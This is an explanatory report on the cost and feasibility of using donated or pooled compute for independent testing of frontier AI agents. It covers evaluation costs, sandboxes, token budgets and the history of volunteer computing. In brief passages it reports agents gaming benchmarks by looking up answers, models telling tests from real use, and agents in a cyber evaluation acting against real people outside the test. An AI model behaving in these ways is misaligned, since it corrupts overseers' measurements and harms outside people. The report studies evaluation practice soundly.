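# Could pooled donated compute sustain independent evaluation of frontier AI systems?

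## What would testing AI with donated compute involve?

In third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer tests an AI system. This takes money, computing power ("compute") and access to the system, and outside testers have struggled to get enough of any of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists "significant financial, capacity, and information challenges". One possible remedy is for members of the public to pool their compute, as volunteers have done for science since the late 1990s. SETI@home used home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations, and Folding@home used them to simulate how proteins fold. It is less clear whether this approach could sustain independent testing of the most capable AI systems, partly because many of them run only on machines that their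 developers control.

### Frontier AI and the people who test it

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. "General-purpose" means that it can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system. The model is the trained program, whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The system is one or more models plus the software around them, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Llama 3.3 as examples of frontier models in March 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken all three.

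An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, given enough hardware. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets an outside program send requests to the model and receive answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, but a testing scheme limited to open-weight models would still miss the newest capabilities.

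An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or mistakenly refuses harmless ones. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a goal, let it act with little supervision, and watch what it does. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents looking up a test's answers online instead of solving the task, and using the wrong credit card to book flights. Testers also do red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Finding no problems in these tests is fairly weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access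 or few resources.

Developers test their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds only a small number of specialised private evaluators outside the companies, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Academic groups such as Kapoor's also evaluate models. Most of these outside evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for anything beyond public access, and they typically get limited time and technical information, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

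This has begun to change for a few testers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, had started on those terms. But the companies choose whom to invite, so a donated pool would matter most to the testers they leave out.

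### One test from start to finish

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, the player searches a practice computer for a hidden line of text called the flag. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, includes such an exercise for AI agents.

Inspect starts a sandbox, an isolated environment (here a small Linux machine inside another computer), and copies the challenge files into it. It sends the model a prompt that explains the goal. The model replies with a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model reads the output and chooses its next command. This continues until the model submits a flag or reaches a limit. The example allows three submissions and 30 messages. A short scoring program then checks whether the answer contains the right flag. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The software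 that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. A better scaffold can raise a model's score, so every result measures the model and scaffold together.

Computing goes into three parts of the process:

- Running the model is usually the heaviest part. It generally takes graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights, and for a closed model those processors are in a data centre that the developer controls or authorises.
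- Hosting the sandbox often needs only an ordinary processor, although some scientific and programming tasks call for a GPU too.
- Grading costs almost nothing when a program can look for a flag. When the answer is a paragraph of advice, testers often have a second model read and score it, which means running another model.

These jobs can run on separate machines. As UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains, Inspect runs the model outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, an arrangement that CAISI, METR and Apollo Research have also adopted. So a volunteer could in principle host the sandbox while a company's servers run the model. It is less clear whether a volunteer should, because the sandbox would be running in their home. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken action against real people outside the test. According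 to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber work until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

One rollout is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A model that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of succeeding in all three. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends repeated attempts for this reason, with the choice of measure depending on whether one success is enough or consistency matters.

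The amount of computation grows quickly when many models are tested on many tasks. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts on nine models and nine sets of tasks. The models processed about 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments they read and write), or roughly 115,000 per rollout. One set of tasks could take weeks if the rollouts ran one after another, so the team spread them over hundreds of rented virtual machines and finished in hours.

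### What volunteers did for SETI@home

Rollouts can be spread across many machines because one rollout does not need the result of another, and volunteer computing relies on the same property. SETI@home's central server divided telescope recordings into work units, each a self-contained piece of computation for a single volunteer's machine. The volunteer installed a free program that fetched a work unit, processed it in the background and sent back the result. The coordinator, meaning the server and the people behind it, checked results against those from other machines and assembled the ones it accepted. In *BOINC*, a description of the software that SETI@home and most similar projects came to use, Anderson (2018) writes that volunteers paid for the machines, electricity and internet connection, while the scientists paid for the server and staff. Anderson also says the method works well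 for large batches of jobs where nobody is waiting for any particular answer, and badly for jobs that need extreme amounts of memory or move a lot of data for each unit of computing. Large AI models can need a great deal of memory.

At least one group has tried to apply the volunteer computing model directly to AI safety research. AuspexAI, which calls itself "BOINC for the AI safety research era", plans a network of volunteer machines that run experiments for researchers, with replicated results and no payment. In April 2026 it was still doing foundational work and had not begun to code its coordinator.

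### Three kinds of donation

SETI@home's volunteers gave time on their own computers. A donor can also give access to a company's model by letting a tester use an account, subscription or credits the donor has paid for. The model runs on the company's servers, so the donor's own computer does very little. Other donors can give money, and institutions can give time in a data centre.

The last of these already happens on a small scale. The non-profit Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip, that the center lends to safety researchers for free. On Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, *Evaluating the safety ethics and values of quantized and finetuned open models* seeks about $5,000 for a desktop machine to test open-weight models continuously as new versions appear. *An independent open source safety benchmark for frontier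 LLMs and AI agents*, also on Manifund, seeks $9,000 of API use to test eight to twelve frontier models, and its organisers refuse money from those models' developers.

Suppose a tester wants to send 1,000 prompts to one model and have a second, smaller model read the answers and count the refusals. The value of each donation depends on whether the model being tested is open-weight or closed.

| Donation | Open-weight model | Closed model |
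|---|---|---|
| Time on donors' machines | 100 machines run the model on ten prompts each, if it fits in their memory | The machines can grade answers but cannot run the model |
| Access to a company's model | Useful only if a hosting company offers the model and donors' machines are too small for it | 100 account holders send ten prompts each, if the company's terms allow it |
| Money or data-centre time | Either one supplies a machine large enough to run all 1,000 prompts | Money buys all 1,000 requests through the tester's own account; data-centre time helps only with grading |

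The comparison with SETI@home fails for closed models. Volunteers do not have the weights, so they could not run these models however many home computers they donated. Their computers could usefully host sandboxes for agent tests, but someone would still have to pay the developer for every reply.

In both columns, it is also hard to know that all 1,000 answers came from the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind an API without notice. They also warn that resellers may serve different quantizations (compressed copies whose weights have been rounded to save memory) under one name. Owners of home machines have the same reason to use compressed copies. A hundred donors could each follow the instructions honestly and still test several slightly different models.

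### What it would take to sustain testing

A small group could send 1,000 prompts once without much organisation. Sustained evaluation means repeating this for each new release, over years, and producing results that outsiders have good reason to believe. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes much of this in its definition of independent evaluation, which requires freedom to choose methods and publish findings, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Groups that designed tests but did not control the infrastructure for running them reached at most partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for instance, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United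 Kingdom led the testing. This finding is probably the best argument for a donated pool, since it suggests that good test designers without their own compute remain dependent on whoever has it.

Donated compute would not be enough, however, because a pool would also need skilled staff to write tests, maintain software and check results. Anthropic notes that models went from 40% to more than 80% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Once nearly every model passes a test, it can no longer be used to compare them, so someone has to keep writing harder ones. The software also needs maintenance. One change to OpenAI's API broke several of the scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues used. The same team had to discard the results from another scaffold, after paying for the runs, when they discovered that data had leaked into it.

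Testing AI with donated compute would also have to meet several conditions. Most basically, donors must give enough of the right resource and keep giving after the novelty wears off. Tests for home machines must be small enough to fit on them and safe enough to run there. People who have no reason to trust the volunteers must be able to check the results, which is harder than it was with telescope data because the same prompt can give different answers on two runs even when the volunteers are honest. The pool also needs permission, because a prompt written to test whether a model refuses a harmful request can look to the company exactly like an attempt at misuse.

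The remaining condition is independence from the companies whose models the pool tests. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a minimum standard for evaluators working inside companies: no ownership or governance by a frontier developer, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings. A pool could meet this standard and still rely on free credits that a developer could withdraw. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, and company credits as resources that it only partly controls.

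## What does an independent evaluation cost?

A tester who turns down a developer's free credits has to pay list prices, and AI agents are expensive to test. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers working to improve the reporting of AI test results, collected the prices of many tests as of April 2026 in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Its main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues ran their 21,730 rollouts. Running nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a rollout.

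That average covers a wide range. When Kapoor's team did the work, a million tokens of input cost $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash but $15 with Claude Opus 4.1. The same amount of output cost $0.40 with Gemini and $75 with Opus. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, the cheapest run cost $7.80 and the most expensive cost $2,829. Accuracy was only 28.5% in the most expensive run, while a different agent reached 57.6% for $1,686.

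PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one agent. API use accounts for about $8,000 of this (at the prices of o1, an older OpenAI model), and a second model that grades the work costs $1,320. Each attempt also uses a data-centre GPU for 12 hours, but at the coalition's rate of $1.50 an hour that is only $360 for all 20 papers. Donated GPUs would therefore save less than 4% of the bill, unless volunteers' machines also did the grading. Donated GPUs could save about half the cost of MLE-bench, where agents train models for 75 data-science competitions, because a single pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which account for $2,700 of the roughly $5,500 total.

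All these prices cover one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, but they can change how an agent is judged. The coalition cites an agent whose success rate on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, drops from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight runs less than 2% of the time, so it must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

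### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Testers can save a lot on fixed question sets, where a model answers each question once. Stanford's 2022 HELM benchmark cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Perlitz and colleagues later found that it could give nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Most questions in a large set add little, because nearly every model gets them right, nearly every model gets them wrong, or another question already measures the same thing. Another group cut MMLU, an exam of 14,000 questions, to 100 questions and could still estimate a model's full score with an error of about 2%.

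Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut, often only dozens or hundreds in total. Each task is a long rollout, and a shortened set has to work for new scaffolds as well as new models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from exam statistics. If a fraction p of agents pass a task, the information it gives about which agents are better is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half pass and 0.09 when nine in ten do. This rule removed 44% to 70% of tasks, and the coalition estimates a 2- to 3.5-fold saving.

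Shortened tests preserved rankings well. In the hardest comparison, which predicted results for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the best way of choosing tasks still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Scores were harder to predict, and the share of variation in full scores that a shortened test could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, but it matters a lot to a safety tester, who usually wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, not how it ranks. The selection rule also discards the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed, where a new ability would first show up.

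Stopping each rollout sooner also saves money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on records of earlier agents' runs to predict whether the current agent would succeed, and halted the rollout once its confidence in the prediction was high enough. This cut the number of steps by 13% to 26% on three benchmarks and changed each agent's success rate by one or two percentage points on average. Early stopping suits tests of ability better than tests of conduct, because a tester who stops an agent early doesn't see what it would have done next.

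Both methods are hard to apply to tests that require training a model. The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing scientific AI models, requires a 12-hour training run for each of 16 datasets at five settings. One model design therefore takes 960 hours on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and costs about $2,400. The tester scores the trained model, so a small sample of questions can't replace the training runs. The coalition knows of no general method for compressing such tests.

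A small budget can still go further if the tester spends it on variety. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's data to work out how far a ranking of models would hold up under new tasks and scaffolds. For one benchmark, their measure of reliability is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

Here M is the variation due to real differences between models, T is the variation due to some models suiting some tasks better than others, S is the same for scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The tester chooses the number of tasks, t, and of scaffolds, s. Adding tasks reduces T/t and the noise but not S/s, and on HAL's data even an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the aim was to rank models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of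 one helped far more, raising projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A well-planned spread could cut costs by up to 83%.

### How the token budget changes the result

Most testers limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI raised that limit and measured how much better the agents did. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two sets of programming tasks. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's own suite of hacking exercises took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

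The token limit has a large effect on headline measures such as the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models in hacking exercises, the time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger limit. A tester who keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore understate both what the newest models can do and how fast they are improving.

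More tokens do not help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Gains also shrink as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found four agent systems still improving at 100 million tokens, but past a certain point a longer session had no advantage over several separate attempts. Separate attempts suit a donated pool because they are easy to divide among donors.

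Such budgets far exceed HAL's average of about 115,000 tokens per rollout. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input the provider has already stored. Fifty million input tokens would cost $500 fresh or $50 stored, and agents reread a lot of stored text. Even at the lower price, $10,000 would pay for only 200 attempts.

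A tester with a fixed budget can try many tasks briefly or a few tasks thoroughly. Brief attempts are fine for comparing models on short tasks. On long tasks, an agent may fail because it lacks the ability or just because it ran out of tokens, so testers should report the score as a lower bound. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. A small pool would benefit from either. Without them, its costs will climb as models take on longer work. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work.

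### Why falling prices do not lower the bill

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. If a pool's $356,000 budget fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $27,000 after one year and $2,100 after two.

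The cost of an independent evaluation will not fall at that rate, mainly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while a safety tester has to run the model being evaluated. On the 555 tasks in simulated business software in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 448 for $4.77 and Claude Opus 5 passed 459 for $191. A business could sensibly pick Luna, but someone who wants to know how Opus 5 behaves has to pay 40 times as much.

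Waiting for a particular model to get cheaper doesn't help much either. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of the same model fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price of a token fell by about 40% a year, entirely because better models arrived at similar prices, but found no fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, though the data cover too few of the cheapest models to refute Epoch's estimate.

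The newest models also tend to use more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the best model uses a hundred times as many, the total cost still rises tenfold. Across all the models they studied, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

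Prices from 2026 are more mixed. A full run of Artificial Analysis's set of tests cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Artificial Analysis reported on September 1 that its successor, Fable 5.1, cost 20% more per task because it produced about 1.7 times as much output. But eight days later GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost, and in November Artificial Analysis found Google's Gemini 4 Neon about 17% cheaper per task than Gemini 4 Carbon. A pool should assume that the cost of testing each new model stays roughly level, with large swings from one release to the next. It should also expect to pay high prices if it tests models as soon as they are released, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest just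 after a model first reaches it.

### A yearly budget for a donated pool

HAL cost $40,000 for nine models, or about $4,444 per model. Running every task eight times would raise that to about $35,600 per model, and evaluating ten new models a year this way would cost about $356,000. Covering that would take about 1,480 donors giving $20 a month each. The table shows how the total changes with the programme.

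| Testing programme for one year | API and computing cost | Donors at $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's nine benchmarks, ten models, one attempt per task | $44,000 | 185 |
| The same with eight attempts | $356,000 | 1,480 |
| The same, plus PaperBench once per model | $451,000 | 1,880 |
| The same, plus PaperBench eight times per model | $1,116,000 | 4,650 |
| HAL's nine benchmarks, twenty models, eight attempts | $711,000 | 2,960 |

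These figures use token prices from September 2025, but newer prices give similar results. Shi and colleagues list the cost of running five agent benchmarks, with 1,736 tasks in total, in June 2026. One pass cost $2,747 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,095 with GPT-5.5 and $5,699 with Claude 5. At those prices, eight passes on ten models would cost between $220,000 and $456,000. PaperBench's cost is less certain because it is based on o1, and a current model could cost much more or less.

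Ten models a year is a modest target. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra appeared within about a week of each other, and developers often release several sizes of a model at once. The tests budgeted in the table are also fairly shallow. Giving each of ten models one attempt at each of 100 hard tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would add $50,000 if the agents used every token and nearly all of them were stored input, or $500,000 if nearly all were fresh input.

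Much smaller projects are possible. The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation is seeking $9,000 on Manifund for API use to test eight to twelve models, or $750 to $1,125 per model. Thirty-eight donors giving $20 a month could cover that in a year. The same $9,000 would pay for two passes of HAL's benchmarks on one model. The foundation plans to test traits such as resistance to manipulation and refusal of harmful requests in different languages. These tests generally need far fewer tokens than a long programming job, so a pool could start with them. But the foundation had raised only about $1,900 in the previous year, the equivalent of eight such donors, so even a project of this size might not find enough donors.

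### Costs that computing does not cover

The table's largest omission is staff. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software, and they also had to build their own system for running rollouts in parallel. The foundation sets aside $4,500 for researchers' time, which would cover little of the staff time a permanent programme needs. Two engineers at, say, $150,000 each including overheads would cost a pool $300,000, nearly as much as eight attempts at HAL. The software and support for a network of volunteers' machines would cost extra.

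Some tests also need human experts to show what a good result looks like. For RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research, METR collected 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' time could cost up to about $57,000. The computing for one pass by an AI agent costs between $140 and $840, not counting API use.

Test questions can leak as well as become too easy. Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a benchmark's answers are in that text, a high score may reflect memorization. Zhu examined nine widely used benchmarks and found score patterns consistent with memorization in six. Replacing a benchmark can take a lot of expert work. PaperBench's grading scheme alone has 8,316 criteria.

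The most expensive questions may be in cybersecurity. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million, more than the whole HAL programme with eight attempts. A flaw also stops being a fair test once its discoverer publishes it, so a pool would have to keep buying new ones. This looks like a poor use of small donations and would probably be hard to explain to donors.

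Money does not solve everything either, since Axios also reports short testing windows and limits on how many requests a tester may send.

### How shared results avoid paying twice

Several groups often pay for the same test. The EvalEval Coalition describes a developer running a benchmark, an academic group repeating part of it, an auditor paying to rerun it on the models it cares about, and a journalist paying again to check the leaderboard. Most of them publish only a single percentage, which gives the next group little to reuse.

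The coalition's remedy is Every Eval Ever, a common file format (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026) and public collection of results that it launched in February 2026. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each file records who ran the test and how, which model they used and whether they reached it through an API, what settings they chose, and how to read the scores. Contributors can also add the model's answer to every prompt. Converters turn records from common testing programs, including UK AISI's Inspect, into the shared format.

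Suppose a pool wants eight attempts at each HAL task from a new model, and another group has already deposited two with the same scaffold and settings. The pool can then pay for only six and save about $8,900. But it needs the results for each task, which the format leaves optional. Two overall scores of 60% don't show whether the agent passed the same tasks both times, so the pool can't use them to measure consistency. The detailed records would also provide the past runs that Shi and colleagues' method learns from.

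The EvalEval Coalition expects that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. That seems right for tests that involve training models, which hardly compress. For other agent tests, the estimate looks too optimistic, because Ndzomga's filter alone saves at least as much. A pool would also have to check where each file came from, since the coalition invites submissions from both developers and outside testers in *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, and a developer's own runs cannot count towards an independent result. On the day a new model comes out, there is usually nothing to reuse, so whoever tests it first pays the full cost.

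## How much computing have volunteers supplied, and what did it take to run?

Donated machine time could cover some of these costs, though not the API charges. In 2020 one volunteer project briefly had more computing power than any supercomputer, but volunteer numbers have since fallen substantially.

### From SETI@home to BOINC

SETI@home started in May 1999. Its founders had planned for 50,000 volunteers, but 200,000 people joined within days and 2 million within a year, according to heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*. Anderson (2022), in *A brief history of BOINC*, recalls that volunteers at one point supplied more than 1,000 years of computer time a day, equivalent to over 365,000 computers running around the clock.

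The scientists could not keep up with what the volunteers produced. Home computers picked 12 billion notable signals out of the telescope recordings, but until about 2016 the team did not know how to do the second half of the analysis. They then used a supercomputer at a Max Planck institute in Hanover to filter out interference, which left a few million signals, and examined the best thousand by hand. About 100 remain, and the team is now checking them with a telescope in China. The volunteers stopped work in 2020, and the team published its results six years later. A pool for AI testing could easily have the same problem and produce far more transcripts than its staff can read.

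SETI@home's first program combined the scientific analysis with the code that fetched and returned work, so all the volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. Anderson separated the two and turned the code for fetching and returning work into BOINC, a platform that any project could use. When SETI@home moved to BOINC, its number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to 300,000, partly because people disliked how complicated BOINC was.

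Other projects did join, and by 2018 BOINC had about 700,000 active devices. Anderson put their combined computing speed at 93 petaFLOPS. FLOPS are floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimals) per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS, a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS.

BOINC is now much smaller. Anderson says in his history that he kept no records, but he puts the number of computers at 60,000 and falling. In August 2026 BOINC's network had about 131,000 active computers, which belonged to about 25,000 volunteers and together averaged 15.2 petaFLOPS. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an active computer, but even by the higher one, BOINC has lost four-fifths of its machines since 2018. The remaining computers average about 116 gigaFLOPS (billions of operations per second) each, slightly less than the 133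 of 2018, although new home computers have become much faster.

These speeds are rough estimates based on credit, the points BOINC gives volunteers according to the estimated number of calculations each job needed. BOINC's website code converts every 200 million credits a day to one petaFLOPS. When two volunteers run the same job so that the coordinator can compare their answers, both receive credit, so the total overstates how much separate work gets done.

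### Folding@home's million machines

Folding@home, which never moved to BOINC, had about 30,000 active devices in early 2020. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report that the network passed a million devices in less than three months after its scientists turned to the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. They estimate a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, five times that of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer. Nobody could measure this directly, because volunteers switch their machines on and off at will. The team counted the processors that took part over three days (about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores) and assumed that each was slower than a card released before 2015, so the true figure was probably higher.

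Volunteers' computers simulated a total of a tenth of a second of protein movement, far more than the few microseconds typical of such studies. In these simulations, Zimmerman and colleagues found more than 50 hidden pockets in the virus's proteins where a drug might bind, and they published the data for other laboratories to use.

Most of the new volunteers soon left. By October 2025 Folding@home was down to about 13 petaFLOPS, just over 1% of its peak. The counting methods differ, but not by enough to explain the drop. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a 2025 discussion on the project's forum, one participant says the project has mostly had 8,000 to 12,000 active users since the pandemic, counting anyone who finishes at least one work unit a week. Another, a member since 2007, attributes the decline to people getting on with their lives and receiving their first power bill. This is only an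 anecdote, but it fits the timing.

A frightening AI incident might bring many volunteers to a testing pool within weeks, but sustained evaluation needs roughly the same capacity every month, including months when AI is not in the news.

### The price of a petaFLOPS

Low cost was one of the main arguments for volunteer computing. In 2018 Anderson estimated that scientists running a typical large project spent about $100,000 a year on a few servers and a part-time administrator, and received about one petaFLOPS of computing. He compared this with renting from Amazon, whose best-value machine supplied 50 gigaFLOPS for $0.24 an hour. Renting one petaFLOPS would have taken 20,000 machines and cost $42 million a year, 420 times as much.

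That comparison was already old when he made it, because the Amazon price came from research published in 2010. Data-centre GPUs have changed the result completely. An H100 has a peak speed of about 67 teraFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the EvalEval Coalition's costing of The Well works out at $2.50 an hour for one. The new calculation is:

1,000 teraFLOPS ÷ 67 teraFLOPS per chip ≈ 15 chips

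15 chips × $2.50 an hour × 8,760 hours ≈ $330,000 a year

Volunteer computing's cost advantage over renting has shrunk from 420-fold to about 3-fold. It disappears for small projects, because most of the $100,000 is a fixed cost. The same money rents between four and five H100s for a year, or about 0.3 petaFLOPS. At BOINC's 2018 average, a project would need around 2,300 volunteer devices to match that. With fewer devices, it would get more computing for its money by renting.

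Whole networks can be priced in the same way:

| Network | Estimated speed | H100s with the same peak speed | Cost of renting them for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOINC, 2018 | 93 petaFLOPS | 1,390 | $30 million |
| BOINC, August 2026 | 15.2 petaFLOPS | 227 | $5 million |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | 1,010 petaFLOPS | 15,100 | $330 million |
| Folding@home, October 2025 | 12.9 petaFLOPS | 193 | $4.2 million |

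In theory, all of BOINC's volunteers now supply about as much computing as 227 rented chips. The five million dollars a year those chips would cost to rent is still several times the largest testing budget in the previous section, though a pool could not spend any of it on API requests.

These figures favor the rented chips in one respect, because real programs rarely reach the peak speed of 67 teraFLOPS. If a program ran at a third of that speed, a project would need 45 chips and pay nearly $1 million, ten times the cost of using volunteers. BOINC's figure is also an estimate, so the true ratio could lie anywhere in this range or somewhat outside it.

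For AI, however, number precision favours data-centre chips. Models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which are less exact but quicker to process. An H100's peak at 16 bits is nearly 1,000 teraFLOPS, so a single chip supplies about a petaFLOPS for about $22,000 a year. Home graphics cards also speed up at lower precision, but generally by less. For AI work that suits a data-centre chip, a new volunteer network with a $100,000 overhead may have no price advantage.

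Anderson's $100,000 leaves out electricity because volunteers pay for it. At 133 gigaFLOPS each, one petaFLOPS takes about 7,500 devices. If each device draws an extra 100 watts for 60% of the day (Anderson's estimate of how often desktop computers are available) and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, each volunteer spends about $79 a year. Together they spend about $590,000, well above the $330,000 for the H100s at peak speed. If they donated that money instead, a pool could rent 27 H100s or buy API access. Anderson points out that data centres need air conditioning, while a home computer's waste heat can replace some heating in a cool climate. In a hot climate such as Texas, the waste heat presumably adds to the volunteer's electricity bill.

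Machines vary widely around that average, however. An RTX 4070, a common gaming card, has a peak of about 29 teraFLOPS and draws about 200 watts. Thirty-five of them would in theory supply the same petaFLOPS for roughly $9,000 of electricity a year, which is cheap because their owners have already bought the cards. A pool that needs machine time should therefore seek a few hundred people with recent graphics cards before many thousands with ordinary laptops.

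Volunteer computing can also be slow. In *A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing*, a simulation that took 2.5 hours on the researchers' own machines took up to 10.8 hours through Ibercivis, a Spanish volunteer network. That delay is harmless for a yearly survey of open-weight models but could be a problem for a tester who wants to publish soon after a release.

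### Why the volunteers left

Anderson had assumed most people would run BOINC if they knew about it. He now thinks the drawbacks can outweigh the appeal: the computer runs hot, the fan gets louder, the electricity bill may rise noticeably, and people at least perceive a security risk. With AI agents, the security risk would be real, given what happened in UK AISI's cyber tests.

Many people never heard of BOINC. "Volunteer computing converts publicity to FLOPs," Anderson writes, and he thinks it needs new coverage every year or so. SETI@home got publicity in 1999 without trying, but BOINC never got similar attention. An IBM publicist promoted the launch of its version for Android phones and got one story, in a financial news service. Anderson also listed magazines for volunteers to approach, but as far as he knows nothing came of it. Partnerships did little better. Sony installed BOINC on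 its laptops as an option for new owners, which brought in about 40,000 computers for a while. The phone maker HTC considered a similar plan but lost interest when a rival released a better phone.

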